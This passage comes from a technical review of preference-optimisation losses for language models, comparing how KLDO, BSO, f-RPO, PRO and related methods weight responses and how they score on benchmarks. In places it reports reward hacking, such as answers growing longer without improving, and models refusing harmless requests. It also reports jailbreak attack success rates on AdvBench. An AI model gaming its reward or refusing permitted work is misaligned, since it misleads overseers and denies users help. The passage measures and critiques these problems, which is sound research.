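The weights on the rejected responses sum to a fixed total, $\beta$, and the chosen responses split the same total equally. The table gives the weights for three rejected responses with $\beta = 1$. With three chosen responses, each would get 0.33 under either loss.

| Policy ratio | KLDO | KLIEP | KLDO, all ratios ten times lower | KLIEP, all ratios ten times lower |
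|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.033 |
| 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.033 | 0.090 | 0.0033 |
| 0.01 | 0.0090 | 0.0033 | 0.0090 | 0.00033 |

KLDO gives the most weight to the rejected response whose probability the policy has reduced least. A smaller $\beta$ makes the shares of weight more even, and at 0.1 they would be 41%, 33% and 26%.

The last two columns show the drawback of the logarithm. The downward push fades under KLIEP as the rejected responses become unlikely, but KLDO's total downward push never does. Lowering every log-ratio in the batch by the same amount, both chosen and rejected, also leaves KLDO's loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't fix the overall level of the ratios even though it has separate terms for the two kinds of response. With one chosen and one rejected response, KLDO is $\beta(\log r_l - \log r_w)$, a margin loss with equal, constant weights.

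During training, Haldar and colleagues replace the batch average in the gradient's denominator with a moving average over recent batches, because a ratio of small-sample averages is biased. This restores some protection until the moving average catches up with the current batch's average, much as with BCO's shift. For example, if the moving average is 0.74 and the current batch's average is 0.37, the rejected weights in the table halve.

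With a single prompt, the loss's free constant lets the probabilities sum to 1 without correction. In the Australian example, KLDO's optimum gives "Canberra" a probability of 80.5%. With many prompts, each needs its own constant, but the loss has only one for the whole dataset, so in general no policy reaches the exact KL divergence stated in the theorem.

### Refusals and attacks

Haldar and colleagues compared two ways of building safety data. For harmful requests, both use a stock refusal as the chosen response and a harmful answer as the rejected one. For harmless requests, "preference" data pair a better answer with a worse one, while "compliance-refusal" data pair an answer with the stock refusal. Neither kind pairs two refusals of the same harmful request, as did the data that caused the loss of refusals reported by Razin and colleagues.

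Llama 3.2 1B had a lower attack success rate when trained on compliance-refusal data than on preference data, for all four losses. This rate is the share of harmful requests in the AdvBench benchmark that produced a bad response. It fell from 22.1% to 10.8% for KLDO and from 8.8% to 6.2% for DPO. With preference data, DPO had the lowest rate of the four, which doesn't fit well with the theory that it separates poorly.

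The next table covers five models trained on compliance-refusal data. Each cell lists the attack success rate, then the AlpacaEval win rate against the KLDO model, both in per cent.

| Model | DPO | KTO | BCO | KLDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.2 / 33.9 | 13.3 / 52.2 | 4.7 / 45.3 | 10.8 / 50 |
| Llama 2 7B | 21.2 / 28.6 | 3.3 / 46.6 | 0.0 / 32.2 | 8.1 / 50 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0 / 11.3 | 4.2 / 18.8 | 1.7 / 12.6 | 2.9 / 50 |
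| Mistral 7B | 87.7 / 59.8 | 40.4 / 46.1 | 3.1 / 54.8 | 1.9 / 50 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4.6 / 39.2 | 1.0 / 50.1 | 0.6 / 53.6 | 0.2 / 50 |

On all five models, whichever of KLDO and BCO is safer is also less useful. This looks like a trade-off, although the paper concludes that KLDO consistently strikes the best balance. Refusals of harmless requests could be part of the trade-off, since a model that refused everything would have an attack success of zero. The paper doesn't count these refusals in its main experiments, even though compliance-refusal data train models directly against them. It also reports no likelihoods for chosen or rejected responses in those experiments.

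Haldar and colleagues also measured the distance between harmful and harmless prompts in the model's hidden representations. Greater distance was associated with lower attack success, with a correlation of −0.44 ($p = 0.027$). This correlation is moderate and comes from a mixture of models and losses, so it doesn't establish that greater distance makes a model safer.

### Safety labels in the pairwise ratio

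Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, start from data in which each pair has one label for the more helpful response and each response has its own safety label, $s = 1$ if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Here the more helpful response can be the dangerous one. Bregman safety optimisation (BSO) subtracts a penalty $C$ from the reward of every unsafe response, then applies the RLHF algebra. The policy's ratio for a pair becomes

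$$R = \left(\frac{r_l}{r_w}\right)^{\beta} e^{C(s_l - s_w)}.$$

BSO uses BPO's loss with this new $R$, and its target is BPO's outcome ratio for the helpfulness labels. With the logistic function, the loss becomes that of SafeDPO, an earlier method that added a safety margin to DPO without deriving the margin.

A large $C$ makes training unstable, so Nguyen and colleagues change the data first. If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap the preference labels. If both are unsafe, they discard the pair. This leaves pairs where both responses are safe and pairs where only the chosen one is safe. As in BPO, both responses in a pair get the same weight, so the safety labels change only how much the pair counts. These are the weights at the start of training, without the common factor $\beta$, with the paper's main settings of $C = 30$ and $\lambda = 0.2$ for the SBA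 function.

| Pair | $R$ | Logistic (SafeDPO) | SBA (BSO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| both safe | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| safe chosen, unsafe rejected | $10^{13}$ | 1.0 | $10^{15}$ |

Nguyen and colleagues chose SBA because it gives more weight to pairs with an unsafe response and leaves the weight on other pairs at 0.5. But if the code follows the published formula, one mixed pair in a batch of 16 outweighs the both-safe pairs by a factor of about $2 \times 10^{15}$. Gradient clipping then shrinks the whole update, so the both-safe pairs contribute practically nothing to it. Only batches without a mixed pair would teach the model which of two safe answers is more helpful. The imbalance would also last a long time, because with $\beta = 0.1$ the two log-ratios would have to differ by 300 before a mixed pair's $R$ fell to 1.

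The swap also weakens BSO's theory, because the proof that BSO recovers the best safe policy assumes the original helpfulness labels. After swapping, every label on a mixed pair favours the safe response, and the SBA loss can fall without limit as the margin grows. Discarding pairs in which both responses are unsafe also removes data that some losses could use. A margin loss can only rank the two responses, but a loss with a separate term for each, such as BCO's, could treat both as bad and lower the probability of both.

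Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 3B on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, and used separate reward and cost models to score the answers to about 3,000 test prompts. In their plots, BSO beats supervised fine-tuning, SafeDPO and two other safety methods on both helpfulness and the share of harmless answers, and its lead is larger for Qwen. BSO also ranked first on both measures for Llama when DeepSeek-V4 was the judge.

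BSO's results depended a good deal on its settings. On Qwen, $C = 30$ gave the best balance among values from 5 to 50, but with that setting BSO was only slightly ahead of SafeDPO on harmlessness. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 0.6 or 1 made both scores collapse. Nguyen and colleagues appear to have chosen these settings using the same test prompts as the main comparison, which may make BSO look better than it is.

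The experiments measured only final answers. BSO's loss allows displacement, as BPO's does, but there are no likelihood curves to show whether it occurred. The paper lists excessive refusal of harmless requests as a risk but doesn't test for it. Average helpfulness was good, which is mildly reassuring, though an average could hide a rise in refusals on some kinds of request.

### From pairs to ranked lists

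Haldar's group next applied the divergence view to reinforcement learning, treating responses with above-average reward as aligned. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) reports that a hybrid of this method and preference training reduced reward hacking (a policy exploiting flaws in its reward model) during safety training. In October 2026, Haldar, Xing and Song extended the same view to ranked lists with a method called f-RPO, described in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*.

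In a ranked list of $k$ responses, a middle response is better than some and worse than others, so f-RPO lets it serve as either the aligned (chosen) or the unaligned (rejected) sample. It picks rank $i$ as the aligned sample with probability proportional to $k - i$, then picks a lower rank $j$ as the unaligned sample with probability proportional to $j - i$. $B_i$ is the total probability that rank $i$ serves as the aligned sample, and $A_i$ is the total probability that it serves as the unaligned one.

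With three ranked responses, the aligned sample is the first response two-thirds of the time and the second one-third of the time. If it is the first, the unaligned sample is the second response one-third of the time and the third two-thirds of the time. If it is the second, the unaligned sample is always the third. The unaligned sample is therefore the second response with probability $A_2 = \tfrac23 \times \tfrac13 = \tfrac29$ and the third with probability $A_3 = \tfrac23 \times \tfrac23 + \tfrac13 = \tfrac79$.

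| Rank | $B$ (aligned) | $A$ (unaligned) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| 3 | 0 | 7/9 |

The ratio of aligned to unaligned preserves the ranking if $B_i A_j \ge B_j A_i$ whenever rank $i$ is above rank $j$. This requires $\tfrac23 \times \tfrac29 \ge \tfrac13 \times 0$ for ranks 1 and 2, $\tfrac23 \times \tfrac79 \ge 0 \times 0$ for ranks 1 and 3, and $\tfrac13 \times \tfrac79 \ge 0 \times \tfrac29$ for ranks 2 and 3. All three inequalities hold. The condition always holds with three ranks because the top response is never used as the unaligned one and the bottom response is never used as the aligned one, so every right-hand side is zero.

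The condition can fail only when there are at least four ranks. Suppose there are four, and the top three serve as the aligned sample 50%, 10% and 40% of the time. Suppose also that the first is always paired with the second, and the second with the third. Then $B_2 A_3 = 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$ but $B_3 A_2 = 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$, so the condition fails. The weights that Haldar, Xing and Song use satisfy it for lists of any length.

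A response doesn't have a fixed rank, since its place depends on which others are in the list. Suppose it is better than a fraction $F$ of what the generator writes, and that the responses are independent samples. Relative to the generator's own probability, its densities at ranks 1, 2 and 3 are $3F^2$, $6F(1-F)$ and $3(1-F)^2$. Weighting these by $B$ and $A$ gives

$$\frac{\text{aligned}}{\text{unaligned}} = \frac{2F}{(1-F)(7-3F)/3} = \frac{6F}{(1-F)(7-3F)}.$$

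This ratio is 0.32 at $F = 0.25$, 1.09 at 0.5 and 3.79 at 0.75, so better responses get higher ratios. The aligned density, $2F$, is the same as the density of the better response in a random pair. Longer lists therefore change only the unaligned distribution, which they shift further towards bad responses.

Preserving the order of the ratios doesn't guarantee that the policy ranks the responses the same way, because the reference model may give a much higher probability to a worse one. If the reference model makes the worse of two responses 1,000 times as likely, and their density ratios differ by a factor of 2, the reverse-KL version of f-RPO makes the better response more likely only if $\beta$ is 0.1 or less.

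### Weights across a list

The two versions that worked best use the reverse KL divergence and total variation. In terms of $A$ and $B$, their losses for one list are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RKL}} = \sum_i \big[B_i\, r_i^{-\beta} + \beta A_i \log r_i\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{TV}} = \tfrac12\sum_i (A_i - B_i)\,\sigma(\beta \log r_i).$$

For a list of two, the total variation loss is half the KTO loss with the reference point at zero, plus a constant. With $\beta = 1$, the derivatives with respect to $\log r_i$ are $A_i - B_i/r_i$ for reverse KL and $(A_i - B_i)\,r_i/\big(2(1+r_i)^2\big)$ for total variation. The table gives their sizes and directions for three ranks, at the start and after all three responses have fallen to a tenth of their reference probabilities.

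| Rank | Reverse KL, start | Reverse KL, all down | Total variation, start | Total variation, all down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 up | 6.7 up | 0.083 up | 0.028 up |
| 2 | 0.11 up | 3.1 up | 0.014 up | 0.0046 up |
| 3 | 0.78 down | 0.78 down | 0.097 down | 0.032 down |

Reverse KL resists displacement more strongly than any of the earlier ratio losses, because its weight on the top response grows without limit as that response's probability falls. This effect is much weaker at the $\beta = 0.1$ used in the experiments, where a top response at a tenth of its starting probability gets only 1.26 times its initial weight. Reverse KL also keeps pushing the bottom response down, so its loss has no lower bound and could encourage squeezing. Total variation, like KTO, puts less and less weight on a response as its probability falls far below its starting value.

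### Results on lists of five

Haldar, Xing and Song took prompts from UltraFeedback and collected five answers to each, using four instruction-tuned models and two sampling settings for one of them. A reward model ranked the answers, and the researchers kept only lists with clear gaps between ranks, which left 1,675 for training and 369 for testing. Before this filtering, the weakest model's answer came last in about 80% of the lists, so a policy could improve its rankings partly by recognising that model's style. Using several models also departs from the theory, which assumes all the responses come from one distribution.

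A trained policy was tested by ranking the five answers by their average log-likelihood per token and comparing that ranking with the reward model's, using Spearman's correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for no relation). PL-DPO extends DPO from pairs to lists.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 0.031 | −0.043 | 0.439 |
| DPO on pairs | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.448 |
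| PL-DPO | 0.113 | 0.047 | 0.453 |
| f-RPO, total variation | 0.149 | 0.129 | 0.486 |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 0.165 | 0.154 | 0.483 |

The gains are many times larger than the reported standard errors over five training runs, though the correlations for the two smaller models remain low. The gains also depend on the choice of divergence. On the 0.5B model, f-RPO scored 0.104 with Jensen-Shannon, BCO's divergence, and 0.093 with KL, the divergence the group had favoured in 2025. (This KL version uses a KLIEP-style term without KLDO's logarithm.) KL scored lowest of the six divergences and below DPO on pairs, so treating alignment as divergence estimation is not enough to beat DPO.

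Total variation was weaker at finding the single best answer. On the 7B model, it ranked the right answer first 28.4% of the time, compared with 29.3% for the untrained model and 30.5% for PL-DPO. Its optimum may explain this, because total variation rewards all responses with a ratio above 1 equally.

On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 mini as judge, the total variation version beat the untrained base model in 55% to 95% of comparisons, depending on the model, and PL-DPO beat it in 49% to 69%. The base models were weak opponents. For example, when the 1.5B base model was asked which dog breed is smallest, it replied with an unrelated question. The win rates therefore partly measure how well each method teaches a base model to answer questions at all.

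The paper shows refusals of harmless requests only in selected examples and gives no refusal rates. In these examples, the 1.5B base model and PL-DPO both refused to explain why many scientists don't believe in God and to suggest search queries about coding, while both main versions of f-RPO answered.

f-RPO's ranking test does use likelihoods, unlike the main evaluations of KLDO and BSO, but it keeps only their order. If all five answers had become equally less likely per token, every correlation would be the same.

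## Does a higher likelihood for chosen responses make a better model?

Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether a general fall in likelihood makes a model worse. Some see the fall as a normal result of training a model that already imitates the chosen responses. Others see it as a sign that the policy is drifting towards text nobody has labelled. A ranking test that ignores the fall, like f-RPO's, is weak only if the fall does make the model worse.

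### When the average has to fall

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that the choice of reference model makes the log-ratios decline. (Two of DPO's inventors were in this group.) Developers often fine-tune a model on the chosen responses before running DPO. If the fine-tuning worked perfectly, the chosen responses would be ordinary samples from the reference model, and their average log-ratio would be

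$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{chosen}}[\log r] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so the average can only stay at zero or fall. Jung and colleagues used the same identity to defend BCO, but applied it to all of the reference model's responses, not just the chosen ones.

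The Australian example shows that such a fall can be harmless. Suppose fine-tuning has made the reference model's answers match the chosen responses exactly, and DPO then reaches its best policy with $\beta = 1$ and the same rewards as before.

| Response | Reference, and share of chosen responses | After DPO | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.675 | 0.911 | 0.30 |
| "Sydney" | 0.229 | 0.042 | −1.70 |
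| "I don't know" | 0.095 | 0.047 | −0.70 |

The model now gives the right answer 91% of the time, up from 68%, even though the average log-ratio of the chosen responses is −0.25. The average is negative mostly because the model has become less likely to give the wrong answer, "Sydney", which appears among the chosen responses.

The argument justifies a fall in the average likelihood of chosen responses, but not every fall in the likelihood of a particular response. In the one-word experiments by Razin and colleagues, "No" was the only chosen response to its prompt, so its probability could have risen to 1. Instead, OLMo-1B almost stopped giving that answer, although the identity did not require this.

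The identity also shows how far the policy has moved, but not whether it has improved. With this reference model, a policy that answered "I don't know" 95% of the time, as in "both down", would have an average of −2.47. That is a larger fall than −0.25, but a policy that moved just as far in a useful direction would have the same average.

Once the reference model matches the distribution of chosen responses, no loss, including a ratio loss, can raise their average likelihood on new examples. So when a loss does raise it, as NCA did, part of the rise may come from supervised learning that the earlier fine-tuning didn't finish.

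### Likelihood and win rates

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, measured how the likelihood of chosen responses relates to model quality. They trained two instruction-tuned Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss that also rewards the chosen response, and tried six values of each loss's main setting. They used about 62,600 preference pairs from UltraFeedback and a private set of more than 100,000 pairs.

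During training, the researchers recorded the average log-likelihood per token of held-out chosen and rejected responses. They also had the models answer 433 prompts, and a reward model scored each answer and GPT-3.5-Turbo's answer to the same prompt. The sigmoid of the difference between the two scores gave a win probability.

The best models were usually in the middle of the likelihood range, not those with the highest likelihood for chosen responses and the lowest for rejected ones. When win probability was plotted against chosen likelihood, a quadratic curve had a typical error 24% smaller than a straight line for the 7B model and 26% smaller for the 35B model. A quadratic never fits worse than a line, but a reduction this large suggests that the relation really is curved. Models with very wide margins between chosen and rejected responses also tended to have lower win probabilities,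 especially those trained with DPO and IPO after 1,000 steps.

This evidence is mostly correlational. Under DPO, the chosen likelihood falls during training, so a low value often just reflects a long run or a weak penalty for leaving the reference model. Quality might peak and then decline because of some other effect of longer training.

Shi and colleagues came closest to intervening on likelihood when they added a supervised loss on the chosen responses to DPO, at four strengths and three values of $\beta$. The win probability barely changed when the extra loss had little effect on the chosen likelihood, and the model sometimes got worse when the loss raised that likelihood. This is evidence against the idea that a higher likelihood is always better, and it is consistent with likelihood having some effect of its own.

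They explain the peak by a trade-off between variety and recall. Models with a lower chosen likelihood used a wider range of phrases across prompts, while models with a higher chosen likelihood did better on two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Answer style may account for part of the difference in factual scores. When the question was where Dakar is on the map, the answer "Senegal" got full marks for word overlap, while a correct full sentence got 8.7%. But the trend on Natural Questions was similar when GPT-4o judged correctness.

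Shi and colleagues propose monitoring the ten most likely next tokens to tell when training has gone too far. Under DPO, the entropy of these ten rises at first, because other tokens catch up with those of the chosen response. If the entropy then starts to fall, other tokens have taken the lead, and this turning point often coincided with the peak in win probability. Squeezing would also produce a late fall in entropy. The hinge loss failed differently. Its entropy kept rising, but the total probability of the ten tokens shrank, so the model picked unlikely tokens more often.

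*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports consistent over-optimisation with DPO, IPO and SLiC on models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, at a range of distances from the reference model. These results support keeping log-ratios near zero, as RDRO's developers want to do. Like the Cohere experiments, though, the runs didn't include a density-ratio loss, so they can't show whether such a loss has its own best level of chosen likelihood.

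### Where the probability goes

The main argument for treating the fall in the chosen responses' likelihood as a fault is that total probability is fixed. If the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely, other responses, which the loss does not evaluate, must become more likely. Guo and colleagues call the result reward hacking without a reward model. They add that fine-tuned models give labelled responses far higher likelihoods than meaningless text, so forgetting alone tends to lower them, and DPO does not push them back up once the margin is wide.

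Taken literally, the argument is weak for long responses. A 200-token response with a probability of one half for each token has a total probability of about $6 \times 10^{-61}$. Reducing that to zero frees a negligible amount of probability for other text. The reduction matters only if it also lowers the probability of similar responses that the model might actually write.

Some evidence suggests that it does. The rephrased responses that Ren and Sutherland tracked didn't become more likely under DPO either. The loss of refusals that Razin and colleagues found is stronger evidence, because it appeared in what the models wrote.

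Guo and colleagues looked for reward hacking by checking for a common symptom, answers that get longer without getting better. They trained Pythia 6.9B on Anthropic-HH with $\beta = 0.1$. Under DPO, the answers became much longer during training and the win rate against the chosen responses dropped substantially. Under KTO, the average answer length also grew, from 113.6 to 235.6, and the win rate dropped by 6.6%, even though a general fall in likelihood does change KTO's loss. Longer answers must therefore have some other cause as well. Shi and colleagues found no significant correlation between chosen likelihood and answer length in either of their models, so length is a doubtful proxy for displacement.

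### Restoring DPO's missing comparisons

Whatever the fall does to quality, a loss can prevent it without estimating a density ratio. Guo and colleagues do this with proximalized preference optimisation (PRO), which starts from DPO. With $R = (r_l/r_w)^\beta$ as before, the DPO loss for one pair splits into two parts:

$$\log(1+R) = -\tfrac12\big(\beta\log r_w - \beta\log r_l\big) + \tfrac12\big[\log(1+R) + \log(1+1/R)\big].$$

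The first part pushes the likelihood of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, with the same constant weight. The second part is a regulariser. It doesn't depend on which response the labeller picked, and it is smallest when the two responses have equal policy ratios.

The regulariser needs no labels, so it could compare every pair of responses the model might write. Ordinary DPO applies it only to labelled pairs, and Guo and colleagues argue that this is why the loss doesn't fix the overall level of the two responses' likelihoods. If the regulariser covered all responses, lowering both labelled likelihoods together would widen their gap from the other responses and raise the loss. They prove that in this case, if a best policy exists, all unlabelled responses have the same policy ratio, with favoured responses above it and disfavoured ones below.

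Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so PRO treats all the unlabelled ones as a single outcome, called a hyper response. Its probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled responses, which takes almost no computation. In the pairwise version, the loss amounts to DPO plus artificial ties between each labelled response and the hyper response.

In the Australian example, "I don't know" is the hyper response. If labellers always prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney", DPO keeps widening the margin between them indefinitely. With $\beta = 1$ and half the sampling weight on labelled responses, PRO settles at 72% "Canberra", 20% "Sydney" and 8% "I don't know". Compared with the hyper response, the policy ratio is then 1.70 times as large for "Canberra" and 0.59 times as large for "Sydney".

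In "both down", PRO would raise the likelihood of both labelled responses by taking probability from "I don't know". The density-ratio losses for pairs in the DIL, DDRO and RDRO families never raise a rejected response's likelihood, however far it has fallen. PRO's reversal should limit squeezing, but a small $\beta$ weakens it, just as it weakens NCA's correction. With $\beta = 0.1$, the figures of 1.70 and 0.59 become about 196 and 0.005.

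Guo and colleagues report that preferred responses became more likely under PRO. They compared PRO with DPO, KTO and NCA on Mistral 7B, using UltraFeedback and the same range of $\beta$ for each method. The table gives each method's best results, with length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval 2. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and ARC consists of science questions.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | IFEval | ARC |
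|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 8.7 | 4.87 | 2.4 | 51.5 |
| DPO | 18.4 | 5.52 | 19.2 | 61.8 |
| KTO | 17.4 | 5.98 | 25.7 | 55.4 |
| NCA | 17.2 | 6.03 | 26.4 | 58.6 |
| PRO, paired labels | 20.2 | 6.06 | 29.0 | 61.3 |
| PRO, unpaired labels | 20.5 | 6.06 | 30.1 | 59.8 |

PRO did best on three of the four, but the comparison between DPO and NCA is more useful for judging ratio losses. With the same data, model and search range, NCA was well ahead of DPO on IFEval and MT-Bench but behind on AlpacaEval and ARC, so the ratio loss was not clearly better.

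PRO's extra setting, the strength of the regulariser, mattered most when one kind of label was scarce. After Guo and colleagues discarded 99% of the good responses in Anthropic-HH, PRO won 5.6% of comparisons at the original strength and 57.2% at seven times that strength, while KTO won 22.6%. Guo and colleagues also raised $\beta$ by up to a hundredfold, but this did not fix the problem, so a loss may need a control other than $\beta$ when the data is very unbalanced.

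### How precise the two weights have to be

PRO changes what the loss compares. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, keep the original loss and adjust only the two gradient weights. Write $d_w$ and $d_l$ for the weights, $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients, and $c$ for the cosine similarity between the gradients. When $c$ is positive, a small step lowers the rejected response's likelihood without lowering the chosen one's if

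$$c\,\frac{\|g_l\|}{\|g_w\|} \;\le\; \frac{d_w}{d_l} \;\le\; \frac{1}{c}\,\frac{\|g_l\|}{\|g_w\|}.$$

They call this range the disentanglement band. Below it both likelihoods fall, and above it both rise. The band combines the two conditions that Yuan and colleagues had derived for gradient entanglement, but the new form makes the role of similarity clear. In the second row of the entanglement table, the similarity $c$ is 0.992, which explains the narrow range of 1.6 to 1.625. If the gradients kept their lengths but had a similarity of 0.5, the band would run from 0.81 to 3.22 and include DPO's equal weights.

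Separate terms for the chosen and rejected responses help only if they put the weights in the band. In the measurements by Chen and colleagues, DIL's cross-entropy loss stayed near the middle of the band, and on Mistral 7B it lowered the likelihood of the rejected response without lowering that of the chosen response much. CPO, a margin loss with a supervised term, was often at or above the band's upper edge, so both likelihoods rose. DDRO left the band on Pythia 2.8B despite its separate terms.

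Their remedy, reward calibration, moves the weights to the middle of the band, where $d_w/d_l = \|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$. Yuan and colleagues had also proposed this ratio. Reward calibration multiplies the chosen weight by a factor and divides the rejected weight by the same factor. For DPO in "rejected down", with the gradient lengths from the second row, the factor is 1.27 and the weights change from 0.091 each to 0.115 and 0.072. To limit the extra computation, the method measures only the gradients near the model's output and smooths the ratios over recent steps. Training Mistral 7B took 11.4 hours with calibration and 11 without it.

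Calibration replaces the balance of upward and downward pushes in density-ratio losses with one based on gradient lengths, so DDRO with calibration no longer targets $p_{\text{good}}$. If calibrated ratio losses work just as well, the statistical reason for the original weights can't explain why these losses work.

### Margin and ratio losses on the same data

Chen and colleagues trained models with seven losses, each with and without calibration. For each model, they used the same data, number of passes and learning rate with every loss. The table gives averages over six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and maths. TI-DPO is a version of DPO that gives more weight to important tokens.

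| Loss | Mistral 7B | Mistral, calibrated | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.26 | 36.44 | 44.80 | 45.28 |
| SimPO | 36.36 | 36.37 | 45.52 | 45.78 |
| CPO | 35.86 | 36.25 | 45.30 | 45.31 |
| TI-DPO | 36.20 | 36.20 | 45.07 | 45.18 |
| DIL, cross-entropy | 36.39 | 36.34 | 43.72 | 45.05 |
| DIL, LSIF | 36.23 | 36.38 | 45.12 | 45.35 |
| DDRO | 16.53 | 36.34 | 45.25 | 45.20 |

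DPO's 12-point gain on Mistral is the most striking result and probably the least trustworthy. Without calibration, DPO scored 11.66 on MMLU-Pro, 29.12 on BIG-Bench Hard and 22.70 on ARC. DDRO had exactly the same three scores, but it also scored zero on both maths benchmarks, so the DDRO model was plainly broken. DPO's maths scores were normal, including 37.6% on GSM8K. A model that can solve those problems shouldn't score at chance level on ARC, so a fault in the evaluation seems more likely than a real collapse in DPO's performance.

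DDRO's failure is easier to believe, because Chen and colleagues give the unsmoothed loss, which can become undefined during training.

Without those two runs, the uncalibrated Mistral scores range from 35.86 to 36.39. The reported standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 0.7 points in each average, so the margin and ratio losses are indistinguishable. After calibration, the scores for all seven losses are within a quarter of a point of each other.

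On Qwen, the only clear outlier is DIL's cross-entropy loss, whose weights had stayed within the band. It scored 41.3 on MMLU-Pro, while every other loss scored between 44.3 and 44.8, with a standard error of 0.45. Calibration raised its score to 44.8.

The lack of differences may be due more to the training than to the losses. Chen and colleagues trained small adapter layers on Mistral at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-7}$, which may have been too low to change the model much. They also didn't tune the rate for each loss, although losses with different gradient weights may need different rates. Guo and colleagues did try several values of $\beta$ for each loss, but both groups were testing a method of their own.

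Calibration made more difference on Pythia 2.8B, where the learning rate was more than 300 times higher. DPO's score on ARC rose from 34.0 to 37.1 and SimPO's from 32.6 to 37.0, while scores on MMLU-Pro and MUSR rose in some cases and fell in others. On AlpacaEval 2, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as judge, calibrated DPO had a win rate of 70.6% against the baseline. Calibrating DIL's cross-entropy loss gave a win rate of 51.4%, so calibration added little to a loss that already weighted the two responses separately.
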